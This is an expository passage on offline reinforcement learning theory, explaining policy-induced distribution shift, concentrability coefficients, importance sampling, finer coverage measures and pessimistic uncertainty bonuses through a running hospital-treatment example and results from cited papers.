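# Policy-induced distribution shift and concentrability in offline reinforcement learning

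## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why does the learned policy leave its data?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that learns how to make decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. Like other reinforcement learning, it searches for a rule, or policy, that earns as much reward as possible over time. Most reinforcement learning methods are online, in which the learner tries an action, observes what happens and adjusts. An offline learner has only the record, or log, and cannot try anything. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation and online education as natural uses. In these settings, people are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately, and an online learner's early mistakes would affect real patients or students.

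A learned policy should outperform the one that produced the logged data, so it has to act differently somewhere. Acting differently leads to situations and choices that the data rarely contain, which is called policy-induced distribution shift. Error estimates that hold on the logged data can then fail for the policy that was chosen using them.

### The hospital as a Markov decision process

Suppose a hospital wants to learn a treatment rule for intensive-care patients from its own records. The standard model is a Markov decision process. Each hour, the patient is in some state s, and the staff choose an action a. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) uses the same setup, with vital signs as the state and the choice of treatment as the action. A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and a reward R(s, a) scores the hour, say from 0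 to 1 for how stable the patient is. The model assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Hospital records fit this assumption imperfectly, since a doctor may have reacted to something at the bedside that nobody wrote down.

A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.99 and hourly steps, that is 100 hours. J(π) is the expected return of π, and the value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards.

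Value functions have a consistency property on which most algorithms rely. The Bellman operator T^π takes any candidate value function f and replaces each value with a one-step prediction:

(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[f(s′, a′)],

where s′ follows P(· | s, a) and a′ follows π(· | s′). The true Q^π is the only function that this operation leaves unchanged. For any other f, the difference f − T^π f is the Bellman error. If f values a dose at 60 and the one-step prediction is 55, the Bellman error there is 5.

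The logging policy is whatever produced the log, here a mixture of many doctors' habits. The data distribution d^D(s, a) is how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. The occupancy measure of a policy is the corresponding frequency when that policy runs, with later visits discounted:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a under π).

Theorists usually treat the log as independent draws from d^D, but real hospital records come as whole stays. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) marks this difference by distinguishing between data drawn from a fixed distribution and data collected by running a policy.

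Jiang and Xie give an exact identity that shows why the two distributions matter. Write J_f(π) for the return that f predicts for π. Then

J_f(π) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · (average of f − T^π f over d^π).

The average is over d^π, the distribution of state-action pairs the new policy visits, but a learner can measure errors only over d^D. Suppose γ is 0.99, so no return can exceed 100, and f is exactly consistent everywhere except on one risky drug combination, where its Bellman error is 0.5. Doctors used the combination in 0.1% of logged hours, so the average error over the log is 0.0005, which looks negligible. A policy that spends 20% of its discounted time on the combination has an average error of 0.1, and f overstates its return by 10. The density ratio at that pair, d^π divided by d^D, is 200. In its basic form, a concentrability coefficient is the largest such ratio.

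### Small differences compound

Each hour's treatment affects the patient's condition in the next hour. Suppose the new policy departs from what the doctors would have done in only 5% of hours, independently from hour to hour. Over a 24-hour stay, it never departs for 0.95^24, or about 29%, of patients. For the other 71%, it departs at least once. After that, the patient may be in a condition that rarely arose under the doctors' treatment, where value estimates rest on fewer records and the policy's next choice is less reliable too. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes the same process, in which small output errors shift behaviour and the shifted behaviour changes the states on which the policy has to perform.

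How much this harms performance depends on the environment. Ostrovski and colleagues found the video game Pong an exception to their otherwise poor results, and they point out that it has only three actions, which in many states have no irreversible effect. A late dose of painkiller may likewise have no lasting effect, unlike surgery.

### The optimizer favours overestimates

Compounding would occur even if the new policy differed from the doctors' choices at random. But an optimizer picks the action with the highest estimated value, which may rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high. If ten treatments are equally good and each has an independent, unbiased estimate with a standard error of one point, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

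Uneven logs make this worse. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options whose mean rewards are 1 and 0, where each observation has normal noise of variance 1. The log holds N − 1 observations of the good option and one of the bad option. Choosing the option with the higher average observed reward loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however large N is. As N grows, the expected loss actually approaches about 0.16, the chance that the single observation of the bad option exceeds 1. Similarly, if a hospital's only record of a useless drug is a lucky recovery, ten thousand more records of the good drug will not show that the useless one doesn't work.

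Where the log has no observations, the learner has to generalize from the data it has. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) gives an example with two states and two actions. The log contains only the behaviour of the best policy, which takes action 1 in the first state, earning a reward of 1, and action 0 in the second, which earns nothing but leads back to the first. A kernel-based method values an action by averaging over its logged uses in similar states, and here it has only one use of each action. It therefore values action 1 more highly in both states and repeats it forever, though action 1 earns nothing in the second state. So even a log of optimal decisions can yield a bad policy, because it doesn't show the results of worse actions.

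Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error and attribute it to missing data, to transition estimates that reflect the log instead of the true environment, and to training that weights each state by its frequency in the log. Many algorithms then spread the error through bootstrapping, which means using their own value estimates as training targets. Q-learning, for example, sets its targets using the highest-valued next action, so an inflated value for an untried action spreads to earlier states, even those with plenty of data.

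### What supervised and online learners have instead

In supervised learning, the task is to predict labels for examples from a given source, and the predictions usually don't affect which examples arrive. A program that reads chest X-rays, for instance, doesn't usually change which patients come for an X-ray. Held-out examples therefore give a reliable estimate of a classifier's error. For any fixed classifier, 10,000 independent examples determine the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, a standard bound that Jiang and Xie treat as the foundation of supervised learning. A held-out set of hospital stays doesn't provide this guarantee for a new treatment policy, because it shows what happened to patients under their doctors' decisions. Researchers can reweight the stays to resemble the new policy, but the weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

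Online learners also change their own test distribution, but they collect data from it and can correct their errors. If an online agent overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a lower reward than expected and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation can even be useful online, since it leads the agent to explore what it does not know. An agent learning from a fixed log can't try the action, so the overestimate remains. Correcting the estimate online does require acting on it, so in the hospital a patient would have to receive the overrated drug.

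### One dataset, two agents

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in 2018 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains one neural network to estimate values and another to choose actions that score well on those estimates. One agent gathered data. A second agent, running the same algorithm, learned from that data and acted in the simulator only for evaluation. The researchers repeated the experiments with five random seeds and three kinds of log:

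- **Final buffer:** the first agent trained for 1 million steps with heavy random noise in its actions, and the second then learned from everything it had stored.
- **Concurrent:** both agents trained side by side for 1 million steps on the same stored transitions, with milder noise.
- **Imitation:** a fully trained agent supplied 1 million transitions of expert behaviour.

The second agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three tests. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents trained on the same experience, yet the gap appeared in every trial. The agents differed in their initial networks and in which of them chose the logged actions. With expert data, the second agent soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. Broad data was enough in easy settings, as DDPG learned well on two toy tasks from 5,000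 steps of purely random behaviour.

Later experiments confirmed the effect and clarified when it occurs. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained standard algorithms on 10 million transitions from one partly trained agent playing Atari games. The resulting policies did worse than that agent. The same paper reports a contrary result by Agarwal and colleagues, who came close to online performance using an agent's entire training history of 50 million steps. A training history contains the choices of many successive policies, including bad ones, so it covers far more of the mistakes a new policy might make.

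Ostrovski and colleagues reproduced the gap between the active and passive agents across 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps of training on identical data, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Bootstrapping had been a main suspected cause, but it amplifies the problem rather than being its root cause. When the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets, its overestimation disappeared, yet it still failed in all but the easiest games.

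In their sharpest test, they removed almost every other difference by freezing one copy of a trained agent to generate data and letting a second copy, with identical weights, keep learning from that data. The second copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even when its only task was to predict the returns that followed each logged action, which is ordinary supervised regression. Prediction error on the logged distribution was low throughout. Performance collapsed because the network misestimated the values of actions the frozen copy rarely took, and the resulting policy sometimes chose those actions. The test shows directly that accuracy on the logged data does not carry over to a policy built from the same estimates.

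When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless it is strongly constrained. That goes beyond their evidence, which comes mostly from one family of algorithms, run without safeguards on games and small control tasks. The success with 50 million varied steps also fits poorly with the conjecture. The narrower claim that a log from one nearly deterministic policy is a poor basis for learning a different policy seems well supported.

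### When the environment responds

Deploying a policy can change the effects of a given treatment in a given state, which we have so far assumed to be fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the deployed policy. For example, pedestrians behave differently around self-driving cars, and recommender systems change how their users behave. In the paper's notation, each policy π has its own decision process M(π), with transitions P_π and rewards r_π.

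Rewards can also change in response to the deployed policy. This problem is separate from policy-induced shift, and density ratios do not detect it. Mandal and colleagues give a one-state example that could describe two antibiotics, each of which loses strength the more the hospital uses it. If drug A has a share θ of prescriptions, A earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and B earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. A log with equal use of both shows A earning 0.4 and B earning 0.6, so an offline learner prescribes B every time. Coverage is excellent, with a density ratio of only 2 for B, and more data would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise. But once the hospital uses only B, θ is 0 and B earns 0.5 instead of 0.6.

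*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) labels the occupancy measure with both a policy and a transition function. An ordinary density ratio compares how often two policies reach a state-action pair under the same transition function, so it doesn't account for a change in what happens at that pair.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies users who adapt gradually, so that today's environment depends on yesterday's as well as on the current policy. The usual remedy is to retrain repeatedly until the policy is optimal in the environment it creates. Such a policy is stable but may not be the best available, as *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses. In the antibiotic example, always prescribing B is stable and earns 0.5, while prescribing A a quarter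 of the time earns 0.525. With finitely many samples, each round of retraining is also an offline problem whose log comes from the policy then in use, so the first kind of shift remains. In this setting, Mandal and colleagues need an assumption about overlap between occupancy measures to prove that retraining converges.

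## How is the distance between the data and a policy measured?

Reweighting logged stays to resemble a new policy is called importance sampling. Suppose that each hospital stay lasts H steps and that the logging policy π_D chose its actions with known probabilities. Importance sampling multiplies the return of each stay by the weight

[π(a_0 | s_0) / π_D(a_0 | s_0)] × … × [π(a_{H−1} | s_{H−1}) / π_D(a_{H−1} | s_{H−1})]

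and averages the results over all n stays. The weight is the probability of the whole stay under π divided by its probability under π_D. The environment's transition probabilities occur in both and cancel, so the hospital doesn't need to know them. If π_D gives some probability to every action that π might take, the average is an unbiased estimate of J(π).

Jiang and Xie point out that with this estimator, offline learning can follow the same procedure as supervised learning. The hospital estimates the return of every candidate policy, picks the best and checks it on held-out stays. This works well enough for industrial use when decisions are one-step, often with a little randomness added to the running system's choices so that its log stays informative.

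Over many steps, the weights become a problem. Let C_A be the largest one-step ratio π(a | s)/π_D(a | s). The weight of a stay can then reach (C_A)^H, and the error bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

|estimate − J(π)| ≲ V_max · sqrt((C_A)^H · log(1/δ) / n).

V_max is the largest possible return, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. Over a 24-step stay, (C_A)^H is about 10 if C_A is 1.1 and almost 17 million if C_A is 2. Jiang and Xie call this exponential growth the curse of horizon. (C_A)^H stays small only when C_A exceeds 1 by at most order 1/H, which restricts the method to policies very close to the doctors' own. Rescaling the weights or combining them with value estimates reduces the variance but generally doesn't remove the exponential growth.

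### Two ten-step examples

Part of this difficulty comes from weighting whole runs instead of single actions. Suppose a process has one state and two actions, A and B, and runs for ten steps. A fair coin toss chose every action in the log, and the policy to evaluate always picks A. Each one-step ratio for A is 1/0.5 = 2, so a logged run of ten As gets a weight of 2^10 = 1024, and every other run gets a weight of zero. A log of 1,024 runs contains one all-A run on average, and with probability 37% it contains none. Yet the same log holds 10,240 actions, about half of them A, which is plenty for estimating A's average reward.

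The one-state example comes from Jiang and Xie, who use it to show that importance sampling can need exponentially many runs for an easy problem. The runs differ as sequences, but they all pass through the same state, and importance sampling makes no use of that fact. (For the same reason it still applies when nobody observes the full state.)

The concentrability coefficient compares how often state-action pairs occur, instead of how likely whole trajectories are:

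C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

By convention, 0/0 counts as 0, and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity. Chen and colleagues note that the coefficient is never below 1, because both distributions sum to 1 and so d^π cannot be smaller than d^D everywhere. In the one-state process, the policy always picks A and half the logged actions are A, so C_π is 2 regardless of the number of steps.

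In a chain of ten states, the correct action in each state leads to the next one, and the wrong action sends the process to a dead end for the rest of the run. If the logged actions were chosen by coin toss, only one run in 2^10 = 1,024 contains the correct action in the tenth state, on average. A policy that always acts correctly takes that action in every run. The density ratio at that state-action pair is therefore 1,024, and so is C_π. Here the large value reflects a real shortage of data on the final correct action.

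The shortage of relevant data depends on the logging policy. If the logging policy had chosen correctly 90% of the time, C_π would be (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9.

Real logs can give a larger coefficient than either example. Liu, Wright and White (2021) observe in *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the coefficient is infinite whenever a policy uses a state-action pair that the log lacks, which is common when the logging policy had little randomness. Even a uniform log can give a coefficient as large as the number of pairs, if some policy spends all its time on one of them.

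Some analyses instead assume that every state-action pair appears in the log with frequency at least μ_min, so every density ratio is at most 1/μ_min. But with a million pairs, μ_min is at most one in a million, so this bound is at least a million, even for a policy whose own C_π is 2.

### Where the coefficient came from

Early error bounds for approximate dynamic programming used the maximum norm, the largest error in any state. Regression doesn't control this norm because it minimizes average squared error, which can be small even when a few states have very large errors. *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (Munos, 2003) replaced the maximum norm with weighted quadratic norms, which required a way to convert errors under one distribution into errors under another.

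Munos's condition required a constant C_μ such that P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C_μ · μ(s′) for every state, action and next state, where μ is the distribution that weights the errors. This means no transition can give a next state much more probability than μ does. Noisy environments satisfy this easily, but a deterministic environment with continuous states violates it because each transition puts all its probability on one point.

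Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, weakened the condition so that some deterministic systems qualify. They start from a distribution ρ over the states that matter, follow an arbitrary sequence of m policies, and compare the resulting state distribution with μ. The largest ratio over all such sequences is the m-step concentrability c(m). They then average over m:

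C_{ρ,μ} = (1 − γ)² · Σ_{m≥1} m · γ^{m−1} · c(m).

The weights sum to 1, and the average is finite if c(m) grows more slowly than discounting shrinks the weights. A finite average is a stronger condition than a bound on C_π for one policy, because c(m) allows a different policy at every step.

They assumed a simulator from which the user could draw transitions at any state, so μ was a design choice and the setting was not offline in the present sense. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, studied a learner that has only a single trajectory from one fixed policy. In that case the logging policy determines the data distribution, and concentrability becomes a property of the log that the learner cannot change.

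In Munos and Szepesvári's theorem, the coefficient multiplies more than sampling error. With quadratic norms, the loss of the final policy is at most

2γ/(1 − γ)² · sqrt(C_{ρ,μ}) · (inherent Bellman error) + ε.

The inherent Bellman error measures how far a one-step update can take a function outside the class the learner can represent. More samples shrink ε but not this term. At γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying this term is 19,800 even when the concentrability coefficient is 1, and poor coverage increases it further.

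### From errors on the log to an error in value

The modern argument for a single policy has four steps. Let f be the learner's estimate of Q^π, and let b = f − T^π f be its Bellman error.

The first step proves the identity from the hospital example, which theorists call the telescoping lemma. Run π, and at each step t take the expected value of f(s_t, a_t) − γ · f(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), multiplied by γ^t. In the sum over all steps, each negative term cancels the next positive one, and only the expected value of f(s_0, a_0) remains. That is J_f(π), the return that f predicts. Subtracting the discounted rewards, whose sum is J(π), turns each term of the sum into an expected Bellman error:

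J_f(π) − J(π) = Σ_t γ^t · E[b(s_t, a_t)] = 1/(1 − γ) · E_{d^π}[b].

Positive and negative errors can cancel in this average. The second step gives up that advantage by moving to squares, since |E_{d^π}[b]| ≤ sqrt(E_{d^π}[b²]).

The third step changes the distribution from d^π to d^D:

E_{d^π}[b²] = E_{d^D}[(d^π/d^D) · b²] ≤ C_π · E_{d^D}[b²].

The fourth step has to bound the remaining term, the mean squared Bellman error on the log, from samples. This is difficult because the squared gap between f and the sampled targets also includes noise from the random next state. Suppose f correctly values a dose at 55, and the patient's next state makes the sampled one-step target either 50 or 60 with equal probability. The Bellman error is 0, but the average squared gap is 25. In ordinary regression, this noise is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one fits best. Here the noise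 differs between candidates because the targets are computed from f itself.

Bellman residual minimization, the method that Jiang and Xie analyse, corrects for this by subtracting the smallest squared gap that any function in the class F achieves on the same targets. The correction works if F contains T^π f for every f in F, which is Bellman completeness. For a class of |F| functions and n independent transitions, the root-mean-square Bellman error on the log is then at most of order V_max · sqrt(log(|F|/δ)/n). Putting the steps together gives

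|J_f(π) − J(π)| ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · sqrt(C_π · log(|F|/δ) / n).

C_π replaces the exponential factor (C_A)^H. For the same guarantee, the chain needs 1024/2 = 512 times as many transitions as the one-state process.

In the hospital example, the rare drug combination has a Bellman error of 0.5 and appears in 0.1% of logged hours, so the mean squared error on the log is 0.00025. Multiplying by C_π = 200, taking the square root and dividing by 1 − γ = 0.01 gives a bound of 22.4, a bit more than twice the true error of 10. All of the slack comes from replacing the mean error with the root mean squared error. The change of distribution adds none here, because the whole error is on the state-action pair with the largest density ratio.

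The formula is much less useful for forecasting how much data a hospital needs. With γ = 0.99, C_π = 2 and log(|F|/δ) = 10, guaranteeing an error of at most 10 on a scale of 100 would take about 20 million logged hours, not counting the constant the formula omits. The formula is better read as showing that the amount of data required grows in proportion to the coefficient.

Iterative algorithms need more coverage. Fitted-Q evaluation repeatedly regresses a new function on targets computed from the previous one, and its analysis requires the log to cover the policy's distribution at each time step separately. In the chain, this raises the ratio at the last pair from 1024 to 10,240, because the policy is certain to be there at step ten but spends only a tenth of its time there. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári showed in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* that the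 influence of early errors decays exponentially, so accuracy matters most in the last iterations.

### Why older analyses require coverage of every policy

The bound above applies to a policy fixed before anyone looks at the data. A learner chooses its policy using the data, which changes what the data has to cover.

Q-learning and similar methods estimate the best achievable value directly. They replace T^π with the Bellman optimality operator T, which assumes that the highest-valued action comes next:

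(T f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of f(s′, a′)].

The learner then follows the greedy policy π_f, which takes the action that f values most in each state. To see how much this loses against an optimal policy π*, split the difference into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π_f) = [J(π*) − J_f(π*)] + [J_f(π*) − J_f(π_f)] + [J_f(π_f) − J(π_f)].

The middle part is at most zero, because no policy looks better than π_f when f does the scoring. Applying the telescoping lemma to the other two gives

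J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · ( E_{d^{π*}}[T f − f] + E_{d^{π_f}}[f − T f] ).

The average over d^{π*} is large when f underestimates the value of the optimal policy's actions. A log that covers the optimal policy keeps this average small, and a learner probably needs such data to find good treatment. The average over d^{π_f}, the learned policy's own occupancy measure, is large when f overestimates the value of the learned policy's actions.

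Suppose the optimal policy never uses the overrated drug combination. Then the average over d^{π*} can be zero, and the log can cover optimal treatment perfectly. But the learned policy keeps choosing the combination, and the other average allows a loss of 10.

To control that average, the proof needs a bound on C_π for π = π_f. But π_f depends on the random sample, so nobody can state the assumption about it in advance. Older analyses solve this by demanding a bound for every policy the learner might output. For a learner that picks from a policy class Π, Jiang and Xie's version of the resulting guarantee is

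J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · sqrt(max over π in Π of C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n),

where π̂ is the learned policy and Π contains π*. This is all-policy coverage. In lecture slides for a course at the University of Washington, Jamieson attaches the same explanation to the assumption, namely that the proof uses the occupancies of both the optimal and the learned policy.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, described this uniform bound as a widely adopted requirement. They proposed a requirement that involves only the optimal policy and that pessimistic algorithms can exploit. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, still use the largest density ratio over all policies, and their guarantees worsen polynomially as that ratio grows.

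Sometimes no log can provide all-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie give the example of a complete tree, in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible final state-action pairs. In any log, at least one of these pairs makes up no more than 1/1024 of the tenth-step data, and some policy reaches that pair every time.

A log of coin tosses gave the same number for the chain, but a better log is possible there. At any step after the first, a run can be in the current chain state or in the dead end, with two actions in each. A log that spread each step's data evenly over these four state-action pairs would keep every policy's density ratio at 4 or less. Coverability is the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve in a given environment. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2023), in *What can online reinforcement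 learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage*, report an equivalent form that is easier to compute. The highest probability with which any policy reaches each pair is summed over the pairs at each step, and coverability is the largest of these sums. It is 2 for the one-state process, 4 for the chain and 1,024 for the tree. A better log would therefore solve the problem in the chain, but no log could bring the tree's all-policy coefficient below 1,024.

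Unlike the tree, some environments with large state spaces allow a small coefficient. In a low-rank Markov decision process, the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the inner product of two d-dimensional feature vectors, one for (s, a) and one for s′. For any policy class in this setting, some data distribution keeps the coefficient of every policy below d times the number of actions, however many states there are. This guarantees only that such a distribution exists, and a hospital's actual records may be distributed very differently.

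### Finer measures

C_π depends on the worst state-action pair, even if the policy rarely visits it or the value functions cannot be wrong there. Several other measures can replace C_π in parts of the theory. In the table, b_f is the Bellman error f − T^π f of a candidate function f, φ(s, a) is a vector of features, and Σ_π and Σ_D are the averages of φφᵀ over d^π and d^D.

| Measure | Definition |
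|---|---|
| Maximum ratio, C_π | max of d^π/d^D |
| Second moment | E_{d^D}[(d^π/d^D)²] |
| Bellman-error ratio | max over f in F of E_{d^π}[b_f²] / E_{d^D}[b_f²] |
| Mean Bellman-error ratio | max over f in F of (E_{d^π}[b_f])² / E_{d^D}[b_f²] |
| Feature covariance | max over directions u of uᵀΣ_π u / uᵀΣ_D u |
| Mean feature | E_{d^π}[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ E_{d^π}[φ] |

The mean Bellman-error ratio never exceeds the second moment or the Bellman-error ratio, and neither of those exceeds C_π. For linear function classes, the two feature measures are upper bounds on the two Bellman-error ratios.

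The **second moment** of the density ratio over the log equals the ratio's average over the policy's own occupancy measure. It also equals 1 + χ², where the χ² divergence is the average of (d^π/d^D − 1)² over the log and is also used as a penalty in training. The second moment is much smaller than C_π when the policy spends little time on the pairs with the highest ratios. If a policy spends 1% of its time on a treatment that makes up 0.005% of the log, and otherwise resembles the log, C_π is 200 but the second moment is about 3. In the chain, the density ratios are 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1024, each for a tenth of the policy's time, so the second moment is 204.6. In the one-state process, C_π and the second moment both equal 2.

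The second moment can also tighten the error bound. For the drug combination that took up 20% of the policy's time, the second moment is 40.6 if the policy matches the log's proportions elsewhere. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the average Bellman error then gives a bound of 10.1 instead of 22.4, when the true error is 10.

Farahmand and colleagues supported this measure with an example of a walk along 1,000 states, in which the policy drifts towards state 1 and the data are uniform. As the walk settles, the maximum ratio approaches 1,000 and the square root of the second moment approaches √1000, about 32. The error bound under squared errors uses the square root of the maximum ratio, which is also about 32, so comparing 1,000 with 32, which they present as a large improvement, overstates the newer measure's advantage. When a policy ends up in one state, the average ratio over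 the states it visits equals the maximum. The newer measure does give an improvement for policies that visit states with high ratios only occasionally.

For the optimal policy in problems with a finite number S of states, Chen and colleagues define a clipped version of the ratio, which replaces d^π with the smaller of d^π and 1/S before dividing by d^D. Under a uniform log, clipping removes most of the penalty for concentrating on a few states. In the 1,000-state walk, the value falls from 1,000 to 1. Their sample-size bounds still include one separate factor of S.

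**Bellman-error ratios** take into account that the learner considers only functions in F. Suppose a hospital opens a new ward that is medically identical to the old one, and every function in F depends on vital signs and treatment but not on the ward. The log has no data from the new ward, so C_π is infinite for any policy that runs there. But each function in F has the same Bellman errors in both wards, so if the mix of patients and treatments is also the same, the Bellman-error ratio is 1.

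**Linear classes.** If every function in F is linear in φ and F is Bellman complete, the Bellman errors are also linear in φ, and the log has to cover directions in feature space instead of individual state-action pairs. Suppose a one-step problem is to choose a dose, and the features are 1 and the dose. The log contains doses of 1 and 3 units in equal numbers. The new policy gives half the patients 0 units and half 4 units. Neither dose is in the log, so the density ratio and its second moment are infinite. The feature-covariance measure is 4, because the new doses have four times the variance of the logged ones and the same average, 2. The mean-feature measure is 1, its lowest possible value here, because the averages are equal.

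The mean-feature measure is lower because it allows errors to cancel. Suppose f overstates the effect of each extra unit by 1 point but is right at 2 units. It is then 2 points too low at a dose of 0 and 2 points too high at a dose of 4, and these errors cancel exactly in its estimate of the policy's average reward. Jiang and Xie warn that this kind of coverage guarantees only an accurate estimate of J(π). A learner that also needs correct values for individual state-action pairs needs the stronger, covariance-based coverage.

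A common simplification is to require that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D is at least some positive constant, which bounds both feature measures for every policy. In the dosing problem, this eigenvalue is about 0.17, which gives a bound of 99 for doses between 0 and 4. The actual values of the two measures are 4 and 1. The bound is loose because it does not depend on the policy.

All the finite values for the dosing policy depend on the drug's effect being linear in the dose. If 4 units are toxic, no linear function can represent the true rewards. The feature measures would still be 4 and 1, but the error bound would no longer follow from them. Nobody could detect the problem from a log that contains only doses of 1 and 3 units. The infinite density ratio, which looked needlessly strict, would then be the more accurate warning.

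## Why can an uncertainty bonus computed from the logs miss the shift the policy causes?

Since an optimizer tends to select overestimates, one defence is to calculate how wrong each estimate could be and subtract that amount before choosing. Researchers call this amount an uncertainty bonus because online learners add it to make little-tried actions more attractive. Subtracting it is a form of pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest lower bound on its value instead of the highest estimate.

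The uncertainty bonus has to be computed from the same log as the estimates. If it reflects the estimates' typical error on the logged data, it can be far too small for the actions a new policy tends to take.

### Three sources of loss

Let π̂ be the learned policy, f the value function behind it and b = f − T^π̂ f the Bellman error. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss of π̂ relative to an optimal policy π* into three terms. They did this for problems with a fixed number of steps. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the discounted form, which in the present notation is

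J(π*) − J(π̂) = 1/(1 − γ) · ( E_{d^π̂}[b] − E_{d^π*}[b] + E_{d^π*}[f(s, π*) − f(s, π̂)] ),

where f(s, π) is the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π takes in s. The terms have names:

- **Spurious correlation** is E_{d^π̂}[b], the cost of overrating what the learned policy does.
- **Intrinsic uncertainty** is −E_{d^π*}[b], the cost of underrating what the optimal policy does.
- **Optimization error** is the remaining term. It is zero or negative if π̂ always takes the action that f rates highest.

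The same two averages of Bellman errors appeared in the argument for all-policy coverage. Jin and colleagues explain why the average over the learned policy is harder to control. The optimal policy is determined by the environment, so it does not depend on which records a hospital happens to hold. The learned policy and the errors in f both depend on those records, so they can be correlated by accident.

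The example of the useless drug shows how this works in a bandit, which is a decision problem with one step and one state. Suppose the drug is worth 0 but its only record is a lucky recovery with a result of 1.4, while thousands of records put the good drug at its true value of 1. The hospital chooses the useless drug and loses 1 compared with choosing the good one. In the decomposition, this loss is the sum of 1.4 from spurious correlation, 0 from intrinsic uncertainty and an optimization error of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4.

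Both estimates in this example are unbiased, meaning that each would average out to the drug's true value over many possible logs. The spurious-correlation term would also average zero if the hospital picked a drug without looking at the log. But the hospital picks the useless drug only when its one record is inflated, so the estimate is too high in every log that leads to this choice.

Splitting the data removes the bias in the estimated value of the chosen drug, but it doesn't improve the choice. Suppose the useless drug has two records, and the hospital uses one to choose a drug and the other to estimate the value of its choice. The second record gives an unbiased estimate, so spurious correlation disappears on average. But the hospital has still chosen the useless drug, and the loss now counts as optimization error because the chosen drug no longer has the highest estimate. The unbiased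 estimate is useful if the hospital can still reject the drug.

In problems with several steps, lucky transitions can mislead instead of lucky rewards. Deng and colleagues imagine a society in which good deeds make a good final state more likely but do not guarantee it, and only the final state brings a reward. In a small sample, some people who behaved badly will have reached a good final state, and a robot that learns from their records without considering uncertainty may treat bad behaviour as rewarding.

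### The bound has to hold everywhere at once

Jin and colleagues also define what a bonus must do to remove spurious correlation. Let T̂f be the learner's estimate, from the log, of the true one-step prediction T f. A function Γ is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw of the log,

|(T̂f)(s, a) − (T f)(s, a)| ≤ Γ(s, a) for all (s, a).

With a fixed number of steps, the bound must also hold at every step. If the learner uses T̂f − Γ as its value function, its values are never above the true one-step predictions. The Bellman error b is then zero or negative at every state-action pair, and so is its average over any policy's visits. Nobody has to predict where the learned policy will go. (The bonus also marks down good actions that have few records, so it has a cost.)

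Because the words "for all" are inside the probability statement, the bounds must all hold at once, which is a stronger condition than each bound holding with the same probability. Suppose there are 100 equally good arms, each with n records whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. For an arm picked in advance, the estimate is within 1.96/√n of the truth with probability 95%. The chance that this holds for all 100 arms together is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The estimate for the arm that looks best is too high by about 2.5/√n on average, and it misses the truth by more than 1.96/√n in about 92% of possible logs.

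Widening the margin to 3.5/√n makes all 100 intervals hold at once with 95% probability. So when every arm has plenty of its own records, less than doubling the margin is enough to protect against the optimizer.

### A small average error can hide a large one

A held-out set gives a much weaker guarantee than an uncertainty quantifier because it measures only the average error over the log. Suppose a reward model, trained on preference data to predict how good a response is, has a mean squared error of 0.01 on held-out responses. Confident answers with invented citations make up 0.1% of the log, and the model overrates them by 3 points. They contribute 0.001 × 3² = 0.009 to the mean squared error, and all other responses contribute the remaining 0.001.

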